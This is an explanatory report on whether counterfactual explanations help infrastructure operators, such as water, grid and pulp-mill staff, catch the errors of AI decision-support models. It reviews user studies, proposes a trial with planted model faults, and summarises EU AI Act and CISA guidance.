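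Only real outcomes can reveal that a model lacks an input it needs. Suppose pipes scored 0.50 fail half the time overall, but 70% of the time on streets where contractors dug last year. The difference suggests damage that the register doesn't record, which no search over the existing inputs could have found.

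## What people learn about a model from counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual that changes an odd input, such as an inspection record, does no good unless the engineer reading it notices the oddity and acts on it. Studies of how people use explanations often merge four outcomes that can differ widely. For an engineer reviewing a replacement list, they are:

- Liking the explanation: the engineer rates it as clear, useful or trustworthy.
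- Predicting the model: the engineer can tell whether the model would list some other main.
- Rejecting errors: the engineer overrules the model when it is wrong and still accepts it when it is right.
- Knowing when the model fails: the engineer knows in advance to distrust, say, the scores of mains made of a rare plastic.

A utility mainly needs its engineers to reject the model's errors and to know when the model fails. But the study whose participants were closest to infrastructure operators mostly measured how much they liked the explanations.

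### Operators at Swedish pulp mills

For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed ten control-room operators during their shifts at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. The operators' tasks include keeping the pulp's Kappa value, which indicates how much lignin remains, close to a target of about 30. When the process becomes unstable, they must judge whether Kappa will stay near the target and, if not, what to adjust.

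The operators already had a way of doing this. They plotted related sensor readings from up to the past eight hours and looked for the cause. If they couldn't find it, they went back weeks, months or even a year to a similar situation to see what had worked.

The researchers built a prototype around this habit. It forecasts Kappa and shows the five most similar past cases in which Kappa was between 27 and 32. A bar chart shows how important each sensor is to the forecast, and another panel plots current readings against those from a past case.

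Five operators from one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. Four said the combination of counterfactuals and feature importance had helped them understand the model's predictions. Three said counterfactuals alone had helped them find an adjustment to make, and one said both had. Nearly all used the comparison panel extensively. Some relied mainly on comparing past cases, so the importance chart may have contributed less than the survey suggests.

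Even if the five people were a random sample of operators, the share of all operators who prefer the combination could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The prototype also gave sensors the wrong names. The researchers noticed too late to fix this and asked the operators to treat the prototype as a mock-up, which must have made it hard to judge whether an explanation made sense for their plant.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their "counterfactuals" were whole past cases instead of the smallest changes that would alter the model's output. The study therefore doesn't show how operators would respond to a sentence such as "with one break instead of three, this main would not be on the list". The questions about understanding mostly tested whether operators could read the charts, for example by finding when the target value was lowest, and a facilitator helped them. The study didn't test whether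 operators noticed a wrong forecast.

The answers about adjustments also call for some caution, because a past case with a good Kappa value shows which readings occurred with that value, but not which of them an operator should copy. The operators seem to have noticed part of this problem, since they asked when each past case had occurred, whether its values came from sensors or the laboratory, and what outside factors had affected the process.

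### Counterfactuals that people make for a model

*Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) had people write counterfactuals for a model to learn from, instead of the other way round. The study used Cognitive Shadow, a system that learns how a particular person makes decisions and alerts them when they depart from their usual pattern. It was intended to help pilots, but the 44 participants were students and employees of a Canadian university, and none were pilots.

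Each participant decided whether a simulated aircraft should stay on course through bad weather, fly around it on one of two routes, or fly over it. After 130 decisions, they made 20 more in which they also changed one feature to make their second choice the best one. For example, someone who preferred to fly around a storm might reduce the fuel needed to fly over it until flying over became the better option. The researchers hoped that these "inverse counterfactuals" would show the system where each person's decision boundary lay.

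For half the participants, the system learned only from ordinary decisions. For the other half, inverse counterfactuals replaced 20 of those decisions. On 20 new cases, the ordinary version matched people's first choice 72% of the time and the counterfactual version 59%. The researchers then trained both versions for every participant, and the rates were 67% and 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The counterfactuals helped more when people made small changes, since larger changes gave the system less information about the decision boundary.

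These results concern what a model learns about a person, so they don't show whether people learn anything about the model. They are more relevant to displays that let operators try their own changes. Ramon Alaman and colleagues report that sonar analysts in an earlier study struggled when they could change many factors freely. If an operator can try changes to 29 pressure sensors at once, the display may need to suggest a few to start with.

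### Liking an explanation

Controlled experiments often find that people like counterfactuals. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne compared them with causal explanations, which give the reason for a decision without saying what would have changed it. People were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to counterfactuals or one of two attribution methods. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

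These ratings don't show whether the explanation changes what people do. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors, who each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. An AI system's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple feature-importance explanation had no further influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. Engineers surveyed by a utility could likewise rate an explanation as useful when it had changed none of their decisions.

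People don't always prefer the counterfactual closest to the original case, which is the one a standard search would return. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. In a second study, the researchers gave 41 people realistic credit applications and used the results to build a two-stage model of how people choose, which predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. Loan applicants probably prefer changes they could make themselves, while an engineer checking a model might prefer a change that is easy to verify in the records. A distance measure based on applicants' preferences would not reflect the engineer's preference.

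*From Facts to Foils* (2025) used six illustrated scenes to study whether people prefer counterfactual or causal explanations for devices such as blinds and air conditioning, and in which situations. The findings may help a designer choose wording, but the research questions concern only preference.

*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) tested a chatbot that turns counterfactuals about heart-disease risk into advice. Among its 34 participants, who knew little about AI, those who had used chatbots before used the explanations more effectively. The study compared experienced with inexperienced users, so it can't separate the benefit of the counterfactuals from that of the chatbot. The researchers recommend rules that block illogical advice, such as telling an overweight patient to exercise less because the model associates exercise with higher risk. A utility's chatbot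 would need a similar rule to block advice to cancel inspections.

### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation that teaches people how a model behaves should help them predict its output for new cases. Warren, Keane and Byrne found some evidence that explanations do help. Their participants predicted the system's decisions more accurately with explanations than without, and slightly more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. The two kinds of explanation differed more in how people rated them than in what people learned from them.

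Participants also predicted better when the explanations used categories instead of continuous quantities. If this holds for engineers, they may learn more about a pipe model from "it would not be on the list if it were plastic" than from "it would not be on the list with 10.2 metres less pressure".

A newer experiment found no such gain. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. Participants received either no explanation or one of three kinds: feature importance, ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each changed input, or interval counterfactuals, which give a range. For the invented flagged pipe, an interval counterfactual could be that the pipe would not be on the list if it were 40 to 50 years old and had a pressure of 50 to 57 metres. Every combination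 within those ranges would remove the flag, so the engineer learns about a region of inputs instead of one point.

The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw a house, the AI's predicted price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations.
2. Participants saw a house without the AI's prediction and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
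3. Participants chose whether the AI or they themselves should make the estimate. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), except when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features from participants.

In the first part of Röber and colleagues' study, interval explanations reduced the error by 0.164 on the study's scale, ordinary counterfactuals by 0.123 and feature importance by 0.097. Only the reduction for intervals was significantly different from zero, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. These results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that interval explanations are better than the other types for understanding and trust.

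The first part also probably did not measure understanding of the model. Participants could see the AI's prediction, and in all groups they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. Moving closer to the AI's price would therefore usually have improved their estimates, whether or not they knew how the AI had reached it. The second part tested understanding more directly, and the explanations made no detectable difference there.

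Earlier experiments disagree similarly. According to Röber and colleagues, studies by Kuhl, Warren and others found that ordinary counterfactuals improved task performance, while Riveiro and Thill, and van der Waa and colleagues, could not confirm an objective improvement in understanding. Röber and colleagues cite the work by Warren and colleagues on both sides, presumably because counterfactuals were more effective than no explanation but barely more effective than causal explanations. Studies of self-reported usefulness and satisfaction are much more consistent. Röber and colleagues also cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a new counterfactual method tested it on people.

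### Rejecting the model's errors

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its pilot used only cases in which the advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge. The pilot therefore could not measure whether people reject wrong advice, and an explanation that persuaded them to accept all advice would have looked like a success.

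In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023), seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They rated how far each patient could move and whether other joints, such as the trunk, were compensating. An AI system suggested a rating, which was sometimes wrong. One version explained the rating with a chart of the three most important features, and the other added sentences saying how those features would have to change for the rating to change.

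With the counterfactual sentences, participants over-relied on wrong ratings 21% less than with the chart alone, but they still did worse than when they worked without the AI. The table shows how much a wrong rating lowered their F1 score compared with working alone.

| Participants | Feature chart | Chart and counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

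Both versions improved people's performance when the AI was right, so the counterfactuals had not just made people reject every rating. This is the most encouraging result for using counterfactuals to protect against errors, but it comes from 17 people, and the counterfactuals reduced the harm of a wrong rating without removing it.

Participants in the study also trusted the version with the chart alone more, giving it a score of 74 out of 100, compared with 45 for the version with counterfactuals. A utility that chose its display by asking engineers which one they trusted more would have picked the one that led to more over-reliance.

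Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested another way to make people question an output, which is to give reasons it might be wrong. Unlike counterfactuals, these counter-explanations do not change the inputs. For a water main with three recorded breaks, a counterfactual might be that it would not be on the list with only one, while a counter-explanation might be that two of the breaks could belong to the main across the street.

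Laypeople answered science questions, and medical doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. It was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in an overconfident version.

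High trust made the doctors worse at catching the AI's errors. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Low trust made them reject more of its correct diagnoses, 68% compared with 40% otherwise.

Showing counter-explanations only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance in those moments by 10–23%, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8–20%. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Showing the counter-explanations every time was less helpful. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust who saw them every time did worse than people who never saw any, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely.

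On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Some of the benefit of a counter-explanation may therefore come from making people stop and think, regardless of its content. A utility could try a pause at almost no cost before building anything more elaborate.

Other kinds of explanation have failed to protect people, including experts, from a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed nine described patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a normal model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy 4.4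 points above the baseline. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations in this trial highlighted irrelevant information that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The trial tested image highlights, not counterfactuals, and an engineer may find a named field easier to question than a coloured region on an X-ray. But the trial is still a reason not to assume that an operator who sees "not inspected" in an explanation will conclude that the score is unreliable.

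*Fool Me Once* (2024) found, in a large study that simulated clinical decisions and included clinical experts, that plain-language explanations led to severe over-reliance, though they could help when combined with highlighted images. Explanations were most useful when they were correct or incorrect along with the advice, because readers could then take a poor explanation as a warning.

Counterfactuals provide this warning only sometimes. "Not inspected" might make an engineer suspicious, but "13.6 years younger" would look equally reasonable whether the score was correct or wrong because of a missing input.

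*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports the idea that an explanation helps people catch an error only if the error is easy to see. In one of its experiments, 31 people checked an AI's route that sometimes went through a wall. They over-relied on the AI less when the explanation highlighted where the route crossed the wall than when the explanation stopped there without comment. The researchers conclude that people don't over-rely when they know the AI is wrong. A wrong pipe score is harder to recognise than a route through a wall, because the information needed to spot it may not be on the screen.

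### Knowing when the model fails

Knowing when a model tends to be wrong is harder than rejecting one wrong output, and few studies test whether people know this. The CLUE experiment by Antorán and colleagues came close, but it tested whether people could predict the model's uncertainty, not its errors.

Lee and Chew give weak evidence for their suggestion that counterfactuals help people estimate how accurate a model is. Their reason is that the trust score of 45 was closer than the score of 74 to the share of ratings that were right (three out of eight), but a trust score of 45 out of 100 doesn't mean that someone expects 45% of ratings to be right. The model also did far worse on those eight ratings than in ordinary testing, where its F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.79 for the two kinds of rating. Someone who learned from these cases to distrust the model would probably have rejected too many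 correct ratings later.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) suggests that showing people real examples is more promising. Participants thought aloud while they decided whether to follow an AI. Explanations that showed similar examples gave them strong and accurate signals that a prediction was unreliable, and helped them rely on the AI more appropriately than feature-based explanations did. The feature-based explanations interfered with participants' own judgement of the outcome and gave them no clear way to tell when a prediction was unreliable.

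This may also explain why some of the Swedish operators complained when the past cases did not closely match the present readings. Zhang and colleagues treat the poor match as a shortcoming of the prototype, and it may be one, but it can also be useful. If the most similar case in years of records looks quite different from today's process, the model is working with unfamiliar inputs.

An ordinary closest counterfactual does not show this signal, as when pipes A and B received identical explanations. If the display had also shown the nearest real pipes, the engineer would have seen that only four were similar to pipe B.

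The table shows which outcomes the main studies measured. A dash means that the study did not test that outcome.

| Study and participants | Liking | Predicting the model | Rejecting errors | Knowing when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 5 operators | 4 preferred the combination | – | – | – |
| Warren and colleagues, users of a test system | Higher than for causal explanations | Slightly better | – | – |
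| Röber and colleagues, 236 people online | – | No significant difference | – | – |
| Lee and Chew, 7 therapists and 10 laypeople | Lower trust than for the feature chart | – | Better than with the chart, worse than without AI | Indirect evidence only |
| Srinivasan and Thomason, laypeople and doctors | – | – | Better when shown at moments of high trust | – |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians | – | – | No significant help | – |
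| Antorán and colleagues, graduate students | – | – | – | Better at predicting uncertainty |

Only some of these explanations were strictly counterfactual. Srinivasan and Thomason gave reasons against the AI's answer, Jabbour and colleagues highlighted images, and Zhang and colleagues showed past cases.

### What can carry over to a control room

The difference between liking an explanation and benefiting from it is probably the finding that applies best to engineers, because it appeared with intensive-care doctors as well as laypeople. A utility should therefore give little weight to engineers' ratings when deciding whether an explanation makes their decisions safer. Ratings are still useful for finding confusing labels or missing information, such as the dates the Swedish operators asked for.

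Expertise probably helps people resist a model's errors, but we can't assume that it is enough. Lee and Chew's therapists lost less accuracy to wrong ratings than the laypeople did. The 457 clinicians were also experts, but the biased model still made them considerably less accurate. The review of medical imaging describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, and the further gain was not statistically significant. Explanations may add little for experts who already benefit from the predictions.

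Infrastructure operators often get much slower feedback than the participants in these experiments. Srinivasan and Thomason told people the right answer after every problem, so their trust could rise and fall with the AI's performance. Operators can get similar feedback on a leak alarm once a crew has dug. But a planner who approves replacing a main will never know whether it would have burst, and may wait years to learn that a main left off the list was in danger. Explanations timed to moments of high trust would be harder to use in planning, and the planner's trust might depend more on how convincing the explanations sound.

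The participants in these experiments also saw many errors. Five of the eight ratings in Lee and Chew's study were wrong, as were about a third of the simulated assistants' answers. Operators of a more reliable system would get less practice at catching mistakes and might become less watchful. Conversely, if a leak detector raises many false alarms, an explanation that encourages doubt might make operators ignore a real leak.

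A control room can use an explanation only if there is time for it. A ten-second pause is trivial for someone planning next year's replacements and probably acceptable for most leak alarms, but it could be a real problem when a power line is overheating. Nobody in these studies had to make decisions under that kind of pressure.

The preference for past cases seems worth building on, because it came from operators' existing work and not only from a survey. A display could show the nearest real cases beside the counterfactual, along with how much they differ from the current case. It should also include a warning that past cases don't show what an adjustment would do. Three of the five Swedish operators chose counterfactuals as their guide to adjustments, and Tešić and Hahn found that reading counterfactuals made laypeople more willing to recommend the changes described in them.

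Letting operators explore the model may also help. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 explanation systems in which interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding, though few systems offered it. The sonar analysts' difficulties suggest that the exploration needs some structure. An engineer could start from a suggested change, such as removing the inspection record, and immediately see how the score changes for this pipe and a few others. That would give the engineer practice in predicting the model's scores, but to learn where the model fails, the engineer would also need to see which of those pipes later burst.

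## Testing an explanation display before operators rely on it

To find out whether a display teaches operators where a model fails, a utility can give them a model whose faults it already knows. None of the infrastructure studies described so far has done this.

### Planting the faults

An analyst makes a copy of the system, so that wrong decisions affect no real pipes, and plants a proxy input, a dead sensor and a type of asset that is absent from the training data. In the invented pipe model, which lists pipes that score 0.40 or more, each fault would produce wrong advice:

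| Fault | Wrong advice | Closest counterfactual, with age held fixed | "Unfamiliar case" warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection is a proxy for leaking joints | List a pipe that a crew inspected on a routine round. It scores 0.50, but its joints are sound and its real risk is 0.20. | Not inspected | None |
| A dead gauge still reads 80 metres | List an uninspected pipe that scores 0.45. Its pressure is now 60 metres, which would give 0.27. | 5.2 metres less pressure | None |
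| The training data contain no mains of one plastic | Leave off a main that scores 0.07, although half the mains of that plastic fail. | Inspected, with 30 metres more pressure | No past mains of this material |

The counterfactual shows the faulty input in the proxy and dead-gauge cases, but only the warning reveals the fault in the plastic-main case. The utility should therefore report results for each fault separately, because an average would hide this difference.

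The trial should use the same search settings operators will use at work. If the search could change age, the closest counterfactuals for the first two pipes would be "13.6 years younger" and "6.9 years younger", and neither would point to the fault.

The analyst needs to know the right answer for every case. The outcome for a single pipe is a poor guide, since a pipe with a real risk of 0.20 still bursts one time in five. In a simulated network, the analyst sets the real risks and so knows the right answers. The analyst should also correct each fault and run the model again to confirm that the fault changes the advice.

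Operators need a fair chance of catching the error with their usual tools. The work order could show that the inspection was routine and found sound joints, a second gauge could show the true pressure, and the burst records could include the plastic mains. Without such clues, the trial would measure only how willing operators are to guess.

Some of the right recommendations should look as odd as the wrong ones, so that an operator can't do well by rejecting anything unusual. These odd but correct cases could include an inspected pipe that does have a leaking joint, a pipe that really runs at 80 metres, and a main of a rare material that the model scores correctly.

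### Comparing displays at working speed

The utility randomly assigns its operators to one of three versions of the screen: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with the plain warning, or the recommendation with the counterfactual instead. If there are enough operators, a fourth group could see both the warning and the counterfactual, since the two should help operators catch different faults.

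Each operator should use only one version of the display, because someone who has learned from a counterfactual that the score depends on inspections will still know it after switching versions. The version without explanations should make operators wait about as long as it takes to read an explanation, since a pause alone can reduce over-reliance.

The participants should be the people who will use the system, working under the time limits of the job. Mussi and colleagues describe a useful way to set those limits for a power grid. Each action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and changing the generators' output takes 9, the operator has 6 minutes to read the screen, check the advice and decide. A planner reviewing a list of mains to replace has far longer, but may have hundreds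 to review.

Mussi and colleagues also note that grid engineers now work out solutions by hand and check them in a simulator. A trial without the simulator would probably make operators look more dependent on the AI than they would be at work.

Feedback should match the job too, so a trial of a replacement list shouldn't tell planners the right answer after each decision.

### A trial of 40 decisions

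Suppose an operator makes 40 two-way decisions, such as whether to list a pipe, and the system's advice is wrong in 10 of them. In a two-way decision, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. These invented results show one typical performance without explanations and one with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
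| Wrong recommendations accepted | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 27 + 4 = 31 | 24 + 6 = 30 |

Over-reliance fell from 60% to 40%, but under-reliance rose from 10% to 20%, and the operator's correct decisions fell from 31 to 30. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would also have got 30 right. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the drop in over-reliance.

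A display can reduce over-reliance by helping operators tell right advice from wrong, or just by making them reject more of everything. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, separates the two:

> d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Without explanations, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. With them, it is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. The operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong barely changed, so the explanations mostly made the operator more sceptical.

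That scepticism could do much more harm in daily use, because a trial has to include far more errors than a good system makes. Suppose only 40 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the operator accepts the same shares of right and wrong advice as before. The operator would make 880 correct decisions without explanations and 792 with them. At these acceptance rates, the display improves accuracy only if more than a third of the advice is wrong. Operators may well become more trusting when errors are rare, so this calculation shows only that the trial's accuracy may not carry over to the job.

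One kind of mistake may also be much more serious than the other. In the trial, the display prevented two acceptances of wrong advice and caused three rejections of right advice, so it was worth having if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting right advice. With 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the ratio would have to exceed 12. That might be true of an alarm for a gas leak, but it is less likely for a replacement list, where a wrong acceptance may only mean replacing a sound main. The utility should decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose a ratio that favours the display it has bought.

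One operator's results are weak evidence, because the difference between six and four acceptances could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 40%, the trial needs roughly 100 wrong recommendations for each version of the screen. That means at least ten operators per version, and probably more, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Testing each fault separately would take several times as many operators. Few utilities have that many control-room staff to spare, so several would have to run the trial together.

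### Asking operators where the system will fail

After the decisions, operators should see new cases with no recommendation or explanation and predict whether the system's advice will be right. They should also write down the conditions under which they wouldn't trust it.

The prediction test needs both faulty and sound cases. Suppose there are 10 faulty cases and 20 sound ones. An operator who expects errors in 7 of the faulty cases and 3 of the sound ones has learned something about the system's limits. An operator who expects errors in 7 of the faulty cases and 14 of the sound ones has learned only to distrust the system, because they expect errors in 70% of cases whether the cases are faulty or sound.

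The written answers show whether operators can say what is wrong with the model. The utility could act on "pipes score too high after a routine inspection", but not on "it is sometimes wrong", which is true of any model. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the knowledge lasts.

The utility should then tell the participants which faults it planted, or they may keep expecting those faults in the real system. It should also be cautious about a good result, since a display that helps with these three faults may not help with a fault that nobody thought to plant.

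### What the screen should state

For the flagged pipe, the search might hold age and the inspection record fixed because a planner can't usefully change either. The screen could then state:

> The model lists this pipe because its score of 0.50 is above the cut-off of 0.40. It would have left the pipe off the list if the pressure had been 10.2 metres lower. This describes the model and is not advice. The pipe's age and inspection record were held fixed in this comparison. Its break rate was allowed to change but stayed the same. Of 400 past pipes with similar records, 200 failed. There are 25 past pipes with similar records at the lower pressure. The effect of lowering the pressure on the real risk is unknown.

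The display lists the inputs that were held fixed, so the engineer can see what the search couldn't test. An engineer who wonders about the inspection record can allow it to vary and search again.

The number of similar past cases gives operators much of the information that an "unfamiliar case" warning would. The display has to define "similar", for example as within five years of age and five metres of pressure. A large number shows only that the recorded inputs are familiar. The pipe with the routine inspection would have the same 400 similar pipes, even though its score is far too high.

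Every explanation should state that the counterfactual isn't advice. In an earlier experiment, such notes only partly corrected lay readers, so the trial should also ask operators what they would do about each pipe. If several propose fewer inspections after reading "not inspected", the wording has failed. When the utility has evidence about an action, such as results from lowering the pressure elsewhere, the last line can give the expected fall in risk and the source of the estimate.

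The wording has to suit the system. A leak alarm could read "there would have been no alarm if sensor A had read 4 metres higher", followed by "check sensor A with a portable gauge". This advice is safe because the check is useful whether the cause is a leak or a faulty sensor. An explanation of a generator schedule needs a list of what the optimiser leaves out, such as power losses and security rules, more than it needs a count of similar cases.

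### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Some fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, here the utility. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Its second point, critical infrastructure, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

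The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left this entry unchanged but clarified what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to a recital, this definition excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as optimising performance or making services more efficient.

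A leak alarm meant to protect people or property would probably still count. A replacement list is harder to classify, because it can serve both safety and the budget, and the provider determines the intended purpose. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and these may help here.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties. Those for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as reasons for changing the Act.

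The Act's high-risk rules cover systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A private utility could therefore buy a leak detector in November 2027 and use it for years without the rules applying. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include systems that some municipal utilities use, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

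The two articles of the AI Act that bear most directly on explanation displays appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's limitations, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act is firmer about disclosing limitations than about explaining individual outputs.

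Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output
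- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

A counterfactual display could be one of those interpretation tools, but neither article mentions counterfactuals or requires a trial of the display with operators. A provider could still use such a trial as evidence. Testing whether operators can predict the system's failures comes close to testing whether they understand its limitations, and the 40 decisions measure over-reliance directly.

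Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the provider states in the instructions that the model is unreliable for a certain plastic, the utility needs a way to alert the engineer who is looking at a plastic main.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system, but it excludes critical infrastructure. A resident whose street isn't on the replacement list can't use it to demand the reason, and neither can the owner of a generator that isn't chosen to supply the grid. Even without this exclusion, the right wouldn't help operators, because it belongs to people affected by a decision.

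### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes and equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main international guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA, the United States' cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom.

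The agencies call it vital to understand the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate and reliable results. This includes knowing how many false alarms and missed events to expect, and how the rate of false alarms compares with the rate of real events.

Suppose a leak starts in a district on 1 day in 200, and the detector catches 90% of leaks but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other days. Over 10,000 days of monitoring, it would raise 45 real alarms and 199 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. An operator needs to know that proportion to judge any alarm, but a counterfactual doesn't include it, so the display could show it beside the explanation.

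The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. They also want vendors to tell customers about any signs they find that an AI can give improper advice. New systems should be tested first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that aren't in live use. A trial with planted faults would fit either stage.

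The guidance encourages operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions, and suggests exploring interpretable models and explanation tools where possible. But it notes that such tools are designed to help AI developers, and calls it "an open question" whether they would be adequate for operational technology. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't recommend counterfactuals or any other particular kind of explanation.
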